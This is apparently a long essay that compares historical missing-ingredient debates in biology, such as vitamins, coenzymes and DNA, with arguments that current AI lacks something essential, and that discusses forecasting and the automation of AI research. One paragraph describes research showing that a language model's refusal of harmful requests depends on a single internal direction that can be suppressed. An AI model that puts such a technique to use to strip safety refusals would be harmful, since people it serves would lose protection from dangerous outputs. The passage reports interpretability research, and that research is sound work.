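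In the late nineteenth century, scientists thought that a complete diet consisted of protein, fat, carbohydrate, salts and water. They had good reason to think so, because these accounted for the energy an animal uses and most of the material in its body. In 1881 the Russian scientist Nicolai Lunin tested the theory on mice. According to *Vitamin A* (2024), adult mice lived well on milk but died on a mixture of the purified ingredients. When he added dried milk to the mixture, the mice survived. Lunin and his colleague Gustav von Bunge concluded that milk contains unknown substances essential to life, as *What Is a Vitamin?* (2025) explains.

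Others repeated the finding several times over the next thirty years. In 1891 researchers found that mice also needed something in egg yolk. According to Sinclair's *The Vitamin B Complex* (1938), the Dutch scientist Cornelis Pekelharing showed in 1905 that a poor diet could cause disease in this way. An experiment in 1909 again found that animals died on the standard ingredients unless they also had milk.

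In 1912, the English biochemist Frederick Gowland Hopkins published the experiments that convinced people. He fed young rats protein, starch, cane sugar, lard and minerals. Some also got a very small amount of milk, and these grew much faster. When he swapped the diets, the rats that had been growing well stopped, and the stunted rats began to grow quickly. So the slow growers had not just been weak animals. The milk couldn't have worked by supplying energy either, because its effect was "out of all proportion" to its calories, as *Newer Features of Adequate Dietaries* (1917) put it. Hopkins called the missing substances "accessory factors", and the biochemist Casimir Funk called them "vitamines" in the same year.

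Doctors had been approaching the same discovery by studying beriberi, a disease that damages the nerves and heart and was common where people ate mainly white rice. The Dutch physician Christiaan Eijkman noticed that chickens got a similar illness if they ate only white rice, and recovered if he added the husks. According to *Clinical and Etiopathological Perspective of Vitamin B1 Hypersensitivity* (2025), Eijkman at first suspected that the rice contained a poison and the husks an antidote. His observations now look like clear evidence that white rice lacks something.

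His first experiments fitted both explanations. A poison was also the natural suspect, since doctors had recently traced many diseases to microbes and toxins. *What the Vitamine Theories Mean in Practice* (1920), an article in a British medical weekly, called it "a rude shock" to learn that the absence of something could cause a disease. Other foods could separate the two explanations, because a diet without rice should be safe if white rice is poisonous, but should still make the birds ill if it lacks a nutrient they need. Eijkman's successor, Gerrit Grijns, found that the birds were missing something that no mix of protein, fat and carbohydrate supplied.

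Even after 1912 the new idea spread slowly. The 1920 article reports that when German experts assessed their country's food supply in about 1916, they still counted only protein, fat and carbohydrate. Later, researchers became too enthusiastic. By 1938 about two new papers on vitamins B and C were appearing every day, and somebody had claimed to find a vitamin T. Sinclair warned that much of this research would not survive criticism. Proof that food contained previously unknown essential ingredients had made it easier to believe in others that didn't exist.

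### DNA, which seemed too simple

Biologists have also made the opposite mistake of thinking that something lacked an essential property it had. For decades, most believed that DNA was too simple to carry heredity.

Biologists once expected genes to consist of protein. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan thought that a gene was probably a protein particle, according to *100 years of the theory of the gene* (2026). Proteins are built from 20 kinds of amino acid, while DNA is built from only four kinds of nucleotide. *Oswald Avery* (2024) explains that four seemed too few to record everything an organism inherits.

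A small number of building blocks is not a serious limit, however. A chain of $n$ nucleotides can have $4^n$ different sequences, and a chain of $m$ amino acids can have $20^m$. The two numbers are equal when

$$n = m\,\frac{\ln 20}{\ln 4} \approx 2.16\,m,$$

so DNA can match the variety of any protein with a chain a little over twice as long.

The better reason for doubt was the chemist Phoebus Levene's theory that DNA contains equal amounts of all four nucleotides. In its simplest version, one group of four repeats along the whole molecule. Four nucleotides have only $4! = 24$ possible orders, so there could be at most 24 kinds of DNA, however long the chain. If that had been true, DNA would have been useless for heredity.

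The first clue that it wasn't came from bacteria that cause pneumonia. In 1928 the British bacteriologist Frederick Griffith injected mice with a harmless live strain and a dangerous strain that he had killed with heat. Some of the live bacteria acquired the dead strain's outer coat and became dangerous. Something from the dead bacteria had transformed them, and they passed the change on to their descendants.

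Oswald Avery, a microbiologist at the Rockefeller Institute, set out to identify this "transforming principle" after recovering from an operation in 1934. It took him and his colleagues nearly ten years (Cobb, 2016, *A Speculative History of DNA*). Even they didn't start with DNA in mind. *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith I* (2025) reports that in one early experiment they checked their extracts for protein, RNA and sugary material from the bacterial coat, but not for DNA.

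Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published their answer in February 1944. They had purified the substance until it was almost entirely DNA, and it could still transform bacteria. Enzymes that break down protein or RNA did not affect it, but enzymes that break down DNA inactivated it. Greenspan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, calls this the first concrete evidence that genes are made of DNA.

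André Boivin in France soon reported similar results in another bacterium, but many researchers still preferred protein. They could reasonably object that a trace of protein might have remained in Avery's samples and produced his results. If DNA was as monotonous as Levene thought, that was the more likely explanation. *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA* (2018) says that Levene's view lasted until 1950, when the biochemist Erwin Chargaff reported that the proportions of the four bases, the parts that differ between nucleotides, vary from species to species. The proportions couldn't vary if every DNA molecule repeated the same group of four. Three years later, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double helix, in which the bases can come in any order.

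### How long each dispute took

The dates in the table are approximate, because specialists rarely all change their minds at once. Each count starts when someone published the claim or the first strong evidence about it.

| Claim | Ingredient | Test | Years to settle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only living things can make organic substances | Vital force | Urea (1828), acetic acid (1845) and many later syntheses | About 30, from 1828 | Not needed |
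| Only living yeast can ferment sugar | A living cell | Buchner's cell-free juice (1897) | About 40, from Pasteur's research of 1857 | Not needed once the cell has made the enzymes |
| No machine could develop as a divided embryo does | Entelechy | No single test, but biologists found signals between cells | Several decades, from 1899 | No evidence that it exists |
| Zymase alone ferments sugar | Coenzyme | Harden and Young's split juice (from 1905) | Under 10 to detect, from 1897, and about 30 more to identify | Really missing |
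| Protein, fat, carbohydrate, salts and water make a complete diet | Vitamins | Hopkins's rats, with and without milk (1912) | About 30, from Lunin's mice in 1881 | Really missing |
| DNA is too simple to carry heredity | Enough variety | Avery's purified DNA (1944) and Chargaff's measurements (1950) | About 20 to 25, from Griffith's experiment in 1928 | DNA had it all along |

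## What the biological cases can and cannot teach about AI

People who expect AI to keep improving sometimes compare its critics to vitalists, because both groups saw something that nobody could explain or build and concluded that it needed a special ingredient. But Harden and Hopkins also started from something that didn't work, and they were right that an ingredient was missing. The comparison is useful only if it helps to distinguish a real missing ingredient, such as a coenzyme, from an imaginary one, such as a vital force.

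### Reasoning from what nobody can yet do

*Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the comparison at length. It quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Kelvin had never seen an X-ray image of DNA, or the fibres that slide past one another when a muscle contracts, so he had little idea how a body could work. According to the essay, he mistook his own ignorance for a feature of living things, and people now do the same with intelligence because nobody understands in detail how brains or large AI systems think. (Like many textbooks, the essay treats Wöhler's urea as a landmark, though a note admits that some historians disagree.)

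In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers explains that vitalists doubted physical mechanisms could do what living things do, such as reproduce and adapt their behaviour. They gave up vitalism once biologists showed that physical mechanisms could. Chalmers thinks consciousness is a different sort of problem, but Garrett (2006) disputes this in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*. Planning and learning, however, are clearly things a system does, so doubts about whether a machine can do them should end when a machine does them.

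The comparison with biology fits best when critics argue from failed attempts. Lüdersdorff's ground yeast produced no gas, and the first language models tested on planning problems produced hardly any valid plans. In both cases, a better method later succeeded without the supposedly essential ingredient.

The complaint that language models just predict the next word also resembles the mistake of thinking DNA too simple to carry heredity. Gilestro points out that a single neuron only passes on signals, yet nobody concludes from this that brains can't reason. Simple operations can do complicated work if enough of them are arranged in the right way. This answers the complaint, but it doesn't show that any particular network has learned to do such work.

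### Where the comparison breaks down

We can't use the six biological disputes to estimate how often critics are right, because they aren't a random sample. Mistaken critics make better stories, so writers retell their stories more often. Now that vitamins are an ordinary part of nutrition, few people remember them as a missing-ingredient argument that succeeded. Suppose 50 of 100 such arguments were right, and writers retell one in five of the wrong ones but only one in 50 of the right ones. Readers would then hear ten stories about mistaken critics and one about a critic who was right.

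Physics offers another case in which something was missing. As Chalmers mentions, nineteenth-century physicists couldn't explain electricity and magnetism by mechanical processes alone, so James Clerk Maxwell and others came to treat electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic parts of the world too.

The essay about Kelvin also has an argument that doesn't depend on counting cases. Brains are physical and intelligent, so engineers can probably build an intelligent machine eventually. This is a good answer to anyone who believes that intelligence needs something beyond physics. But brains are alive, have bodies, contain feedback loops and keep learning, so they don't show that a machine could be intelligent without those properties. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus could accept the whole argument and still expect language models to stall.

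Vitalists and AI critics also tend to argue in opposite directions. Driesch started from an observed fact, that a divided embryo can grow into two larvae, and denied that any machine could do this. AI critics more often start from a mechanism or ability and point out that current systems lack it. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, for example, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, all of which researchers can measure. The paper also says that language models have made no progress on any of them. That is hard to reconcile with the models' results on ARC-AGI and long planning problems, but it is an ordinary factual mistake unrelated to vitalism.

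Jaeger thinks only living things have agency, which makes him look more like a vitalist. But he bases this on how the parts of an organism produce one another, and his account gives engineers something to try to build, which Driesch's entelechy did not. To qualify as an agent, a machine would have to build its own hardware to suit its own goals. Jaeger considers neuromorphic computing, which models chips on nervous systems, a tiny first step in that direction.

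Jaeger is better compared to Pasteur, who found living yeast wherever sugar fermented. Until recently, every known general agent was alive too. A pattern without exceptions suggests a connection, but it can't show which features of living things matter, because they always occur together. Buchner produced fermentation without living cells, and AI developers may be producing ability without life in much the same way. The main limitation of Buchner's result also applies to AI. His juice came from living cells, and language models learn from text that living people wrote, so neither shows that the process could have started without life.

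The comparison with biology can also count against optimists about AI. Before Hopkins, nutritionists wrongly thought they had a full list of what animals need from food. Someone who thinks general agency needs only data, computing power and a transformer may be making the same mistake.

### Removing an ingredient and putting it back

The coenzyme and the vitamins differed from a vital force in that researchers could remove them, put them back and predict the effect, even before they knew the chemical structure.

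AI researchers call the removal part of this procedure ablation. *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, on the website Meaningness, argues that a higher score isn't scientific progress unless researchers know what caused it. To find out, they usually have to test many variants of a program on many variants of a task. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher after OpenAI fixed two faults in the ARC-AGI-3 software, but the higher score doesn't show how much each fix contributed.

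Written reasoning would be easy to test in this way. Researchers could give a model long lists of shuffles of five cups and ask where cup A ends up, under four conditions:

1. The model has to answer at once.
2. It writes out the arrangement after every shuffle.
3. It writes the same amount of meaningless text before answering.
4. It receives written arrangements that belong to a different list.

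The meaningless text is a control, like the phosphate that Harden and Young added by itself. It tests whether the model needs the arrangements or just more computation. The arrangements from another list test whether the model uses what is written. The theory of fixed-depth transformers predicts that as the lists get longer, the accuracy of a model that answers at once will fall toward one in five, the rate for guessing. Writing the arrangements should restore its accuracy, but writing meaningless text should not. On a question that needs only one remembered fact, removing the written steps should make little difference.

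The same design works for memory. Researchers could delete a group of agents' notes halfway through a long project, later give half the agents their notes back, and see which ones recover.

Removing an ingredient can mislead researchers, however, if it damages something else, as the long grinding of yeast may have done. A model that has always reasoned in writing may do badly when it can't, because it has had no practice answering at once, so researchers should also test a model trained to do so. Even a clear result applies only to the design they tested. Just as people need vitamin C in their food but rats make their own, a transformer may need written steps to follow a long series of shuffles that a recurrent network can follow without them.

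Researchers can also remove and restore things inside a network. Gilestro describes work by Andy Arditi and colleagues on 13 language models trained to refuse harmful requests. They found that refusal depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity, and that they could suppress or induce refusal by altering it. Refusing requests is a small part of what a model does, but this direction counts as an ingredient by the same standard as the coenzyme.

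Developers can add or remove a camera, a robot body, notes, tools, feedback loops and changes to a model's weights, but nobody knows how to add "genuine understanding" to a system while leaving its behaviour the same, or how to tell whether it had been added.

### Underestimated animals

Researchers who study animal minds have had similar arguments for decades. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London who studies insects, thinks their mistakes are a warning for AI. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for refusing to credit animals with human-like abilities whatever the evidence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner used "anthropofabulation" for the related bias of judging animals against a flattering picture of how people think.

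New Caledonian crows make hooked tools and use one tool to fetch another. Sceptics explained such behaviour first as instinct, then as conditioned reflex, and then as a specialised adaptation. Most researchers took decades to accept that the birds reason about causes.

Bees have only about a million neurons, yet they appear to do more than react, contrary to what many people assumed. In 2017 Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar water. When the observers had their turn, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the other bee roll one further away. This is convincing evidence that they grasped the task, because a bee that only copied what it had seen would have chosen the further ball.

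Sceptics about animals have sometimes been right. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans usually failed. Pfungst found that Hans had been watching for tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number, and showed that the apparent ability disappeared without them.

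The same biases can affect tests of language models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that researchers may excuse people's grammatical errors as slips while treating a model's errors as proof that it doesn't know the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people in experiments may get instructions and practice rounds that models don't. It also describes a base model that couldn't answer a false-belief test in the required format, but whose probabilities for the possible answers suggested it may still have had the ability being tested.

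*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) criticises "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real ability if its method differs from a person's. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way. A forecast should depend on whether the method keeps working on new numbers.

### Gilestro's seven tests

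Gilestro says sceptics fall into a "mimicry trap" when they decide in advance that some kind of thing can't have an ability and then dismiss any evidence of the ability as imitation. He proposes seven tests for detecting the trap.

| Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | No evidence would change the sceptic's mind |
| Invisible absence | The system supposedly lacks an essence that nobody can observe |
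| Ontological precedence | The conclusion follows from what the system is, whatever it does |
| Consistency | The sceptic wouldn't apply the same standard to people |
| Goal-post | The criterion changes after a system meets it |
| Mechanism | The sceptic dismisses a success because of how the system achieved it |
| Contamination | The sceptic treats learning from data as disqualifying |

According to Gilestro, an argument falls into the trap if it fails any one of the tests for falsifiability, invisible absence or ontological precedence. The other four tests describe objections that may be reasonable in a particular case, so these objections count against a sceptic only when the sceptic uses them indiscriminately.

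He supports the test for invisible absence with probability theory. Let $E$ be the claim that a system has the essence, $B$ the evidence from its behaviour and $M$ the evidence from its internal mechanisms. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(E\mid B,M)}{P(\neg E\mid B,M)}=\frac{P(B,M\mid E)}{P(B,M\mid \neg E)}\times\frac{P(E)}{P(\neg E)}.$$

If the essence makes no difference to behaviour or mechanisms, the evidence is equally likely with or without it, and the first fraction on the right is 1. The sceptic then ends with the same odds they started with, however much evidence comes in. Electrons are also invisible, but evidence can change the odds that they exist, because their existence changes what experimenters should expect to see.

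Gilestro also has a shorter "concession test". He asks sceptics to imagine that AI keeps improving as it has for the past five years, until it matches or beats human experts at unfamiliar tasks, and to say what would make them concede that it isn't just imitating. The answer must describe a test that someone could run and that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or animal, and the sceptic must commit to it in advance. LeCun's example of loading a dishwasher the first time it is asked to comes close to meeting these conditions, since a ten-year-old can do it and anyone can see whether a robot has.

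Gilestro applies the seven tests to nine cases and finds every warning sign except contamination in Floridi's argument that AI has agency without intelligence. But his verdict on Loru and colleagues (2025) is too quick. They had six language models and a group of non-experts judge the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Yet Loru and colleagues described the models as creating an illusion of knowledge, because they relied on associations between words. Gilestro fairly objects that the people's failure was described much more kindly. But the criticism may mean that a model relying on such associations might misjudge a new outlet that imitates a respectable one, which researchers can test.

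The test for ontological precedence also needs care, because some sound conclusions do follow from what a system is. The theorem about fixed-depth transformers, for example, avoids ontological precedence because it predicts which problems a single pass will get wrong. Gilestro himself accepts that how a system was built is evidence. He imagines finding a familiar language model on an alien probe, with no record of how it was made, and suspects that many people would then think it more intelligent. Knowing how it was trained should affect their judgement, but less so as they learn more about what the model can do and how it works inside.

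### When changing the test is fair

AI researchers have long complained that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. They call this the AI effect and sum it up with the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that AI "is whatever hasn't been done yet". Turing made much the same complaint in 1950. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of intelligence after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, as did Go after AlphaGo's victories.

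Turing's test followed the same pattern. In 2024 Jones and Bergen found that people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. Many commentators then said the test measured only fluency or deception. Gilestro admits that many philosophers had rejected the test long before any machine passed it, so they at least had not changed their standards.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026) argue that sceptics who retreat after every AI success aren't offering a scientific hypothesis. They think a fair comparison shows that current systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

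However, a critic can change a test without retreating. In *Will future deep learning models…*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends Marcus and his colleague Ernest Davis for setting language models new problems. He argues that no science should settle permanently on one benchmark, because researchers need more sensitive instruments as they learn more.

A critic can defend replacing a test by saying what the old one failed to measure. Chollet defined intelligence as efficient learning in 2019, and his foundation's later tests kept that definition. The foundation replaced the grid puzzles with games because, it said, developers could train a model on millions of similar puzzles. It also had people play the games and scored models against the human players. A critic who accepts a test until a machine passes it, then calls it trivial without saying what it missed, has no such defence.

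Past exposure to test material is another fair objection if there is evidence for it, as there was with Gemini 3 and ARC's colour codes. Researchers can guard against it by keeping some questions private, writing new ones after a model's training ends, or putting a unique string of characters in their test files and checking whether a model has seen it. Gilestro's example of good practice is a study by Feng and colleagues (2026), who ran a mathematics agent on 700 open conjectures from a database of Erdős's problems. The agent found new solutions to five. The researchers also searched its written reasoning for signs of "subconscious plagiarism", which means repeating a proof from its training data without saying so.

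Gilestro objects only to sceptics who blame exposure no matter what precautions the researchers took. People also learn mathematics from other people's solutions, and nobody thinks this means they can't prove anything themselves.

### Scoring the seven AI arguments

Gilestro doesn't score all seven of the main arguments that AI lacks an essential ingredient. He treats grounding as an open empirical question. He calls embodiment a legitimate concern but largely outside his subject, because he takes it to be about meaning. But LeCun's claim about robots is about ability, so the tests apply to it.

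The table scores the most testable version of each argument. "Pass" means that the warning sign is absent.

| Argument and prediction | Falsifiability | Invisible absence | Ontological precedence | Consistency | Goal-post | Mechanism | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life: AI won't discover new uses for objects | Partly | Pass | Partly | Partly | Pass | Partly | Pass |
| Grounding: a model trained only on text will fail at arithmetic and practical advice | Pass | Pass | Partly | Pass | Partly | Pass | Pass |
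| Body: robots won't learn new chores as quickly as people | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Novelty: AI will need far more attempts than people at unfamiliar tasks | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Planning: models will fail when familiar names no longer help | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Recurrence: models without a lasting internal state will lag in fast-changing situations | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partly | Pass |
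| Continual learning: AI won't improve at a job over months as an employee does | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The argument from life is the weakest. If a program found a new use for a screwdriver, a defender could credit its programmer. The argument's point about listing every use of an object also applies to people. The grounding argument is weakened by Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which rules out learning it from text alone, and by their hedge about translation. Mozer and colleagues weaken their case by calling written reasoning a "cop out", which is a complaint about method, although they support it with an argument about efficiency.

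Less testable versions, such as Searle's Chinese room, score much lower.

An argument that passes is one that evidence could refute, and evidence has largely refuted two of these. Kambhampati's group and Chollet both set clear tests, and language models later did well on them. These critics were still more useful to forecasters than someone whose view no result could refute, because their tests showed when the models had improved.

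Optimists who blame every failure on a bad prompt, poor scaffolding or too little training have a theory that no failure can refute, just as believers in entelechy did. Gilestro thinks researchers should now ask what failures would justify a lower opinion of AI. An optimist could answer by choosing a job, such as podcast editing, and a date. If agents with notes and regular retraining still improved much less than new employees by then, and did the job worse, the optimist would concede that current designs lack something.

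## Whether a missing ingredient stops progress or only delays it

A forecast of AI progress depends both on whether an essential ingredient is missing and on how soon someone can supply it. Hopkins could give his rats the vitamins they lacked in a little milk, long before anyone knew what vitamins were. An engineer who finds that AI agents can't learn a job as people do has no such ready remedy. Some forecasters now expect AI to do much of the research that would supply the missing ingredient.

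### The case that nothing essential is missing

People who think current methods are enough often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who thinks agents must never stop learning. Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly made the mistake of building human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but the programs then lost to simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who wanted a program to understand chess as people do. In speech recognition, too, methods that relied more on computation beat those built on human knowledge.

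On this view, symbols, rules and maps of the world are further examples of things that researchers want to build in by hand but a large network can learn for itself. The Othello model learned to represent the board, and Astra wrote its own rules for unfamiliar games.

Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his "bitter lesson". In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use huge amounts of computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. "The Bitter Lesson" is a good argument against building abilities in by hand, but it doesn't show that the way today's models learn is the right one.

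Steady progress is better evidence. According to *Understanding AI*, time horizons on METR's software tasks rose from about 30 seconds with GPT-3.5 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. In those years critics named arithmetic, planning and unfamiliar puzzles as barriers, but none of the three stopped the growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of ability sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.

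But the critics of 2023 could fairly say that those reasoning models had been trained to work through a problem in writing, and that earlier models lacked this training. The critics were right about the gap, but developers filled it in time to keep the trend going, so anyone who simply extended the trend line still predicted the result correctly. A steady trend therefore shows that developers have been finding what they needed quickly enough, not that nothing was missing. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

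Readers of the blogger Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* picked out one argument that AI companies could keep closing gaps even if the next one needed a completely different design. As long as companies can improve models by scaling up existing designs, they don't need to search very hard for a new one. If scaling stopped working, they would all immediately move their researchers to that search. This is a good reason not to assume that past rates of discovery will continue, though a large effort can still fail for years. Companies already badly want continual learning, and the solution that Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted for 2026 has not appeared.

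### Lists of unsolved problems

Other people point to unsolved research problems, such as continual learning and reliability, that they think scaling won't fix. They argue that extending a trend is unjustified unless you know what causes it, and that nobody can predict how long basic research will take. Some conclude that general AI is very unlikely within five or ten years. They add that AI can't invent the missing pieces itself, because people would first have to invent an AI that can invent things.

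The point about inventing is much less convincing now that AI systems have found proofs that generations of experts had missed. The point about trends is stronger, because most of the upward trends come from work with answers that a computer can check, and we may learn little from them about other kinds of work.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence (AI that is better than the best human experts in every field) might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, a company that makes open models, described a world in which AI excels at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap remains between those settings and real life, and continual learning turns out to be extremely hard. He thought this scenario unlikely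 because reinforcement learning already produces skills that carry over to new tasks.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after about a month. Each model catches up with people in some areas, but whatever it still does badly slows the work as a whole. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive. He thought there might be more of these cycles ahead than people expect.

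Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, thought that whether a missing ingredient stops progress or only delays it depends on how far today's AI recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is very large, a million automated researchers could spend years refining the wrong recipe.

### Putting an argument into a forecast

A forecaster who finds a missing-ingredient argument plausible but unproven can still use it. For a particular task and date,

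$$P(\text{X blocks the task}) = P(\text{X is necessary}) \times P(\text{X is still absent at that date, if necessary}).$$

In an invented example, someone wants to know whether an AI agent will be able, five years from now, to run a small restaurant's bookings, staffing and purchasing for a year without supervision. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this requires continual learning, and a 50 per cent chance that agents will still lack it. The chance that this lack blocks the task is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. The agent might also fail for some other reason, so its chance of success is below 70 per cent.

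A second forecaster might also arrive at 30 per cent, because he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the task requires a living body and is certain that no program will ever have one. Their forecasts match for the next five years but differ after that. Suppose the first forecaster thinks the chance that agents still lack continual learning halves every five years.

| Years from now | Chance that continual learning blocks the task | Chance that the lack of a living body blocks it |
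|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 15% | 30% |
| 20 | 4% | 30% |

The claim that AI lacks an essential ingredient can mean that progress will be delayed or that it will stop permanently, and critics often don't say which they mean. Patel expected agents to learn on the job eventually and was arguing about when, whereas Landgrebe and Smith say that no computer will ever have general intelligence.

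Now suppose a forecaster takes five arguments seriously and gives each a 20 per cent chance of blocking the task. None of them looks very threatening. But if they are independent, the chance that none blocks it is

$$(1-0.2)^5 = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

so there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one does. Someone who dismissed the arguments one at a time, because each was probably wrong, would be far too confident.

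The calculation is only as good as the assumption of independence, which is doubtful here. The arguments about novelty, bodies and learning on the job all say partly that networks need too much data to learn something new. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that current methods have this flaw and nobody fixes it in time. If so, each argument has a 60 per cent chance of blocking the task, and otherwise only 10 per cent. Each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, because $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. But the chance that none blocks the task is now

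$$0.2 \times 0.4^5 + 0.8 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.47.$$

The chance that nothing blocks the task would be 80 per cent if the five arguments were really the same argument. It would be zero if exactly one thing were missing and each of the five critics proposed a different candidate for it, because one of them would have to be right.

A long list of unsolved problems is less discouraging than it looks if many of the items describe the same weakness. Ten independent arguments, each with a 20 per cent chance of being right, would leave AI only an 11 per cent chance of success. But anyone can lengthen a list by splitting its items, which adds no independent arguments. If AI became good at AI research, it might also supply several of the missing ingredients within a few years.

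### Why Patel changed his forecast

Patel accepts that possibility, which is why his forecast changed so much even though he still thinks models lack the same things. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, he still held that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. In terms of the formula, he still thinks human-like learning is necessary for most jobs, but he now thinks it much less likely that models will lack it in 2030.

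His argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from unreliable sums to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. It did this by being extremely persistent and by connecting ideas from different fields, on problems that people had already stated precisely. He thinks AI research suits these strengths even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof may matter mostly for the theory it leads to. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model, and they can find out by trying it.

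Douglas gives the transformer as an example. Many researchers knew before 2017 that attention helped a network process long texts and train in parallel. He thinks somebody could have combined the pieces two years earlier. A system that continuously tried such combinations might have done so.

Patel expects this kind of research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He considers GPT-6 still narrow, but it does almost everything better than GPT-3, and he thinks another jump of that size would produce systems as general as people.

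Cindy Wu objected on X that the hard part of building general AI is deciding what to measure. A company has to turn a vague idea, such as good judgement, into a score that a model can't cheat, and Patel had assumed AI would do this. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, and whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that most of the work on data doesn't need experts from other fields. In a study he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. The main advances in public datasets were in filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers do themselves.

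Patel's video game example weakens his case. GPT-6 already learns unfamiliar games quickly, yet he still can't use it as his video editor, so a model can do well on this measure and still lack the ability he cares about. Measuring that ability directly would mean watching an agent in a job for months, which is slow even if machines run the test. They would need a faster test, and nobody has yet shown that a good one exists. Patel may be right that automated research will supply human-like learning by 2030, but this is the least certain step in his argument, and success in mathematics is weak evidence for it.

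### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

According to Patel's account of Anthropic's figures, Claude "led" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Neither figure shows how much faster the models are improving, since a company can ship eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. *When AI builds itself* also says that AI can't yet design its own successor without people, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

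METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster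 growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would mean an even larger change in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. Let $c$ be the contribution of computing power to the old rate of progress and $s$ the contribution of better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, by a factor $m$, and overall progress doubles, then

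$$c + ms = 2(c+s), \quad\text{so}\quad m = 2 + \frac{c}{s}.$$

If the two used to contribute equally, methods must now be improving three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate takes $3^2 = 9$ times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to roughly 10 because the easy discoveries are made first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

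The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If labour had a weight of only 30 per cent and experiments had the rest, tripling the rate of progress would take $3^{1/0.3} \approx 39$ times as much labour, far more than the increase the staff report.

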